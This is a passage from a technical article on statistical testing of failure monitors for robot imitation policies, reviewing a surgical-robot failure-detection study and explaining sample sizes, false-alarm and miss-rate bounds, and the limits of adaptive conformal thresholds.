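The same numbers apply to missed failures. To support a miss rate below 5%, the monitor has to catch all of 59 test failures, which takes about 590 attempts if one in ten fails. The engineer can instead calibrate on 59 failures and set the threshold at the lowest of their peaks. The miss rate is then below 5% for about 95% of calibration sets, assuming independent failures and a continuous score. However, this threshold is likely to cause more false alarms than one calibrated on 19 failures. Luo and colleagues argue that a guarantee with this kind of confidence needs on the order of 1/ε² examples, and their formula gives about 600 for these values, but it uses a general-purpose inequality that is loose for small error rates.

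Claims about hourly failure rates take far longer to test. A test with no dangerous failures has to last about 3/λ hours to support a dangerous failure rate below λ per hour at 95% confidence. For 10⁻⁵ per hour, that is 300,000 hours, or 34 years of continuous operation by one robot.

### Twenty test successes per task

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* shows what a careful but small test can support. It covers two tasks in simulation, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, and two with a real surgical robot, retracting artificial tissue and inserting a shunt (a small tube). A model trained on successful demonstrations learns how the camera image normally changes after each series of commands, and a score measures how unusual the actual change is. For each task, the team set the threshold at the highest score reached in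 19 successful runs and tested it on 20 others.

| Task | False alarms, wrist camera | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Needle pickup | 0 of 20 | 13.9% |
| Ring over post | 2 of 20 | 28.3% |
| Tissue retraction | 0 of 20 | 13.9% |
| Shunt insertion | 0 of 20 | 13.9% |
| All four together | 2 of 80 | 7.7% |

The overall rate of 2.5% is consistent with the 5% bound, but the test can't confirm a rate below 5% for any one task or for all four together. The two false alarms in the ring task are weak evidence of a problem, since a monitor with a true rate of 5% would produce at least two in 26% of such tests.

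The results are also uncertain because they vary when the score is retrained. Over four training runs with different random seeds, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.7% with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points, and the detection rate averaged 93.4%. The main results come from one of these runs, which did better than average on both measures.

The study had far more data on detection, with 320 failures of 20 types. With the wrist camera, the monitor detected 306 of them, or 95.6%. With a fixed camera, the same method raised no false alarms in 80 successes but detected only 46.2% of failures. Both monitors had the same 5% per-episode guarantee, so it would not have helped anyone choose between the cameras.

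Even with the wrist camera, the monitor missed some kinds of failure more often than others. It caught all 40 failures in which simulated blood covered the lens, but only 13 of 20 in which the robot misaligned the ring with the post. It detected 98.7% of the 230 failures the team caused deliberately and 87.8% of the 90 that occurred naturally. The 87.8% figure is probably the better guide for a claim about undetected failures in deployment, because many of the deliberate disturbances, such as frozen camera images, may be rare in practice.

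These rates count any alarm between the start of the failure and the end of the episode. On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began, but the delay was 3.44 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar position. If the surgeon needs a warning within one second, the relevant detection rate is lower than 95.6%.

The study also reports a detection rate of 96.9% with thresholds chosen after the test to keep the false-alarm rate on each task's successful test episodes at or below 5%. This is a fair way to compare scores, but it isn't evidence for a safety claim, because no engineer could have chosen those thresholds before the test.

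Reports of detection delay should include the detection rate. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector with a low average detection time can still be useless if it flags very few episodes or flags every episode immediately.

### Rates that the method itself enforces

A calibration method can meet its target error rate even when the score is useless, as the grasp test with random numbers showed. The problem shows up only in the other error rate, which is the miss rate for a monitor calibrated on successes.

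A false-alarm rate near the target suggests that the test episodes resemble the calibration episodes if the threshold is fixed, but not if ACI adjusts it, because ACI's update rule brings the average rate close to the target whatever the scores are. If the scores were random and ACI updated the threshold once per success with a 5% target, the monitor would raise false alarms in about 5% of successes. It would also detect only about 5% of failures, if failing episodes were as long as successful ones.

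A report on an ACI monitor should give the detection rate over the same period as the average false-alarm rate, and the share of episodes in which the threshold was so high that no alarm was possible. It should also give the false-alarm and missed-failure rates for each condition, since an average false-alarm rate of exactly 5% could combine a rate of 2% over 900 successes in normal light with 32% over 100 successes in dim light.

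Results for each condition require more test data. To support a false-alarm rate below 5% in each of four conditions, a fixed-threshold monitor needs at least 59 successful episodes without an alarm in each, or 236 in total. For 95% confidence that all four claims are true, a Bonferroni correction raises this to 86 per condition, or 344 in total. ACI's threshold keeps changing, so even with a test of that size, the results would apply only to the thresholds used during the test.
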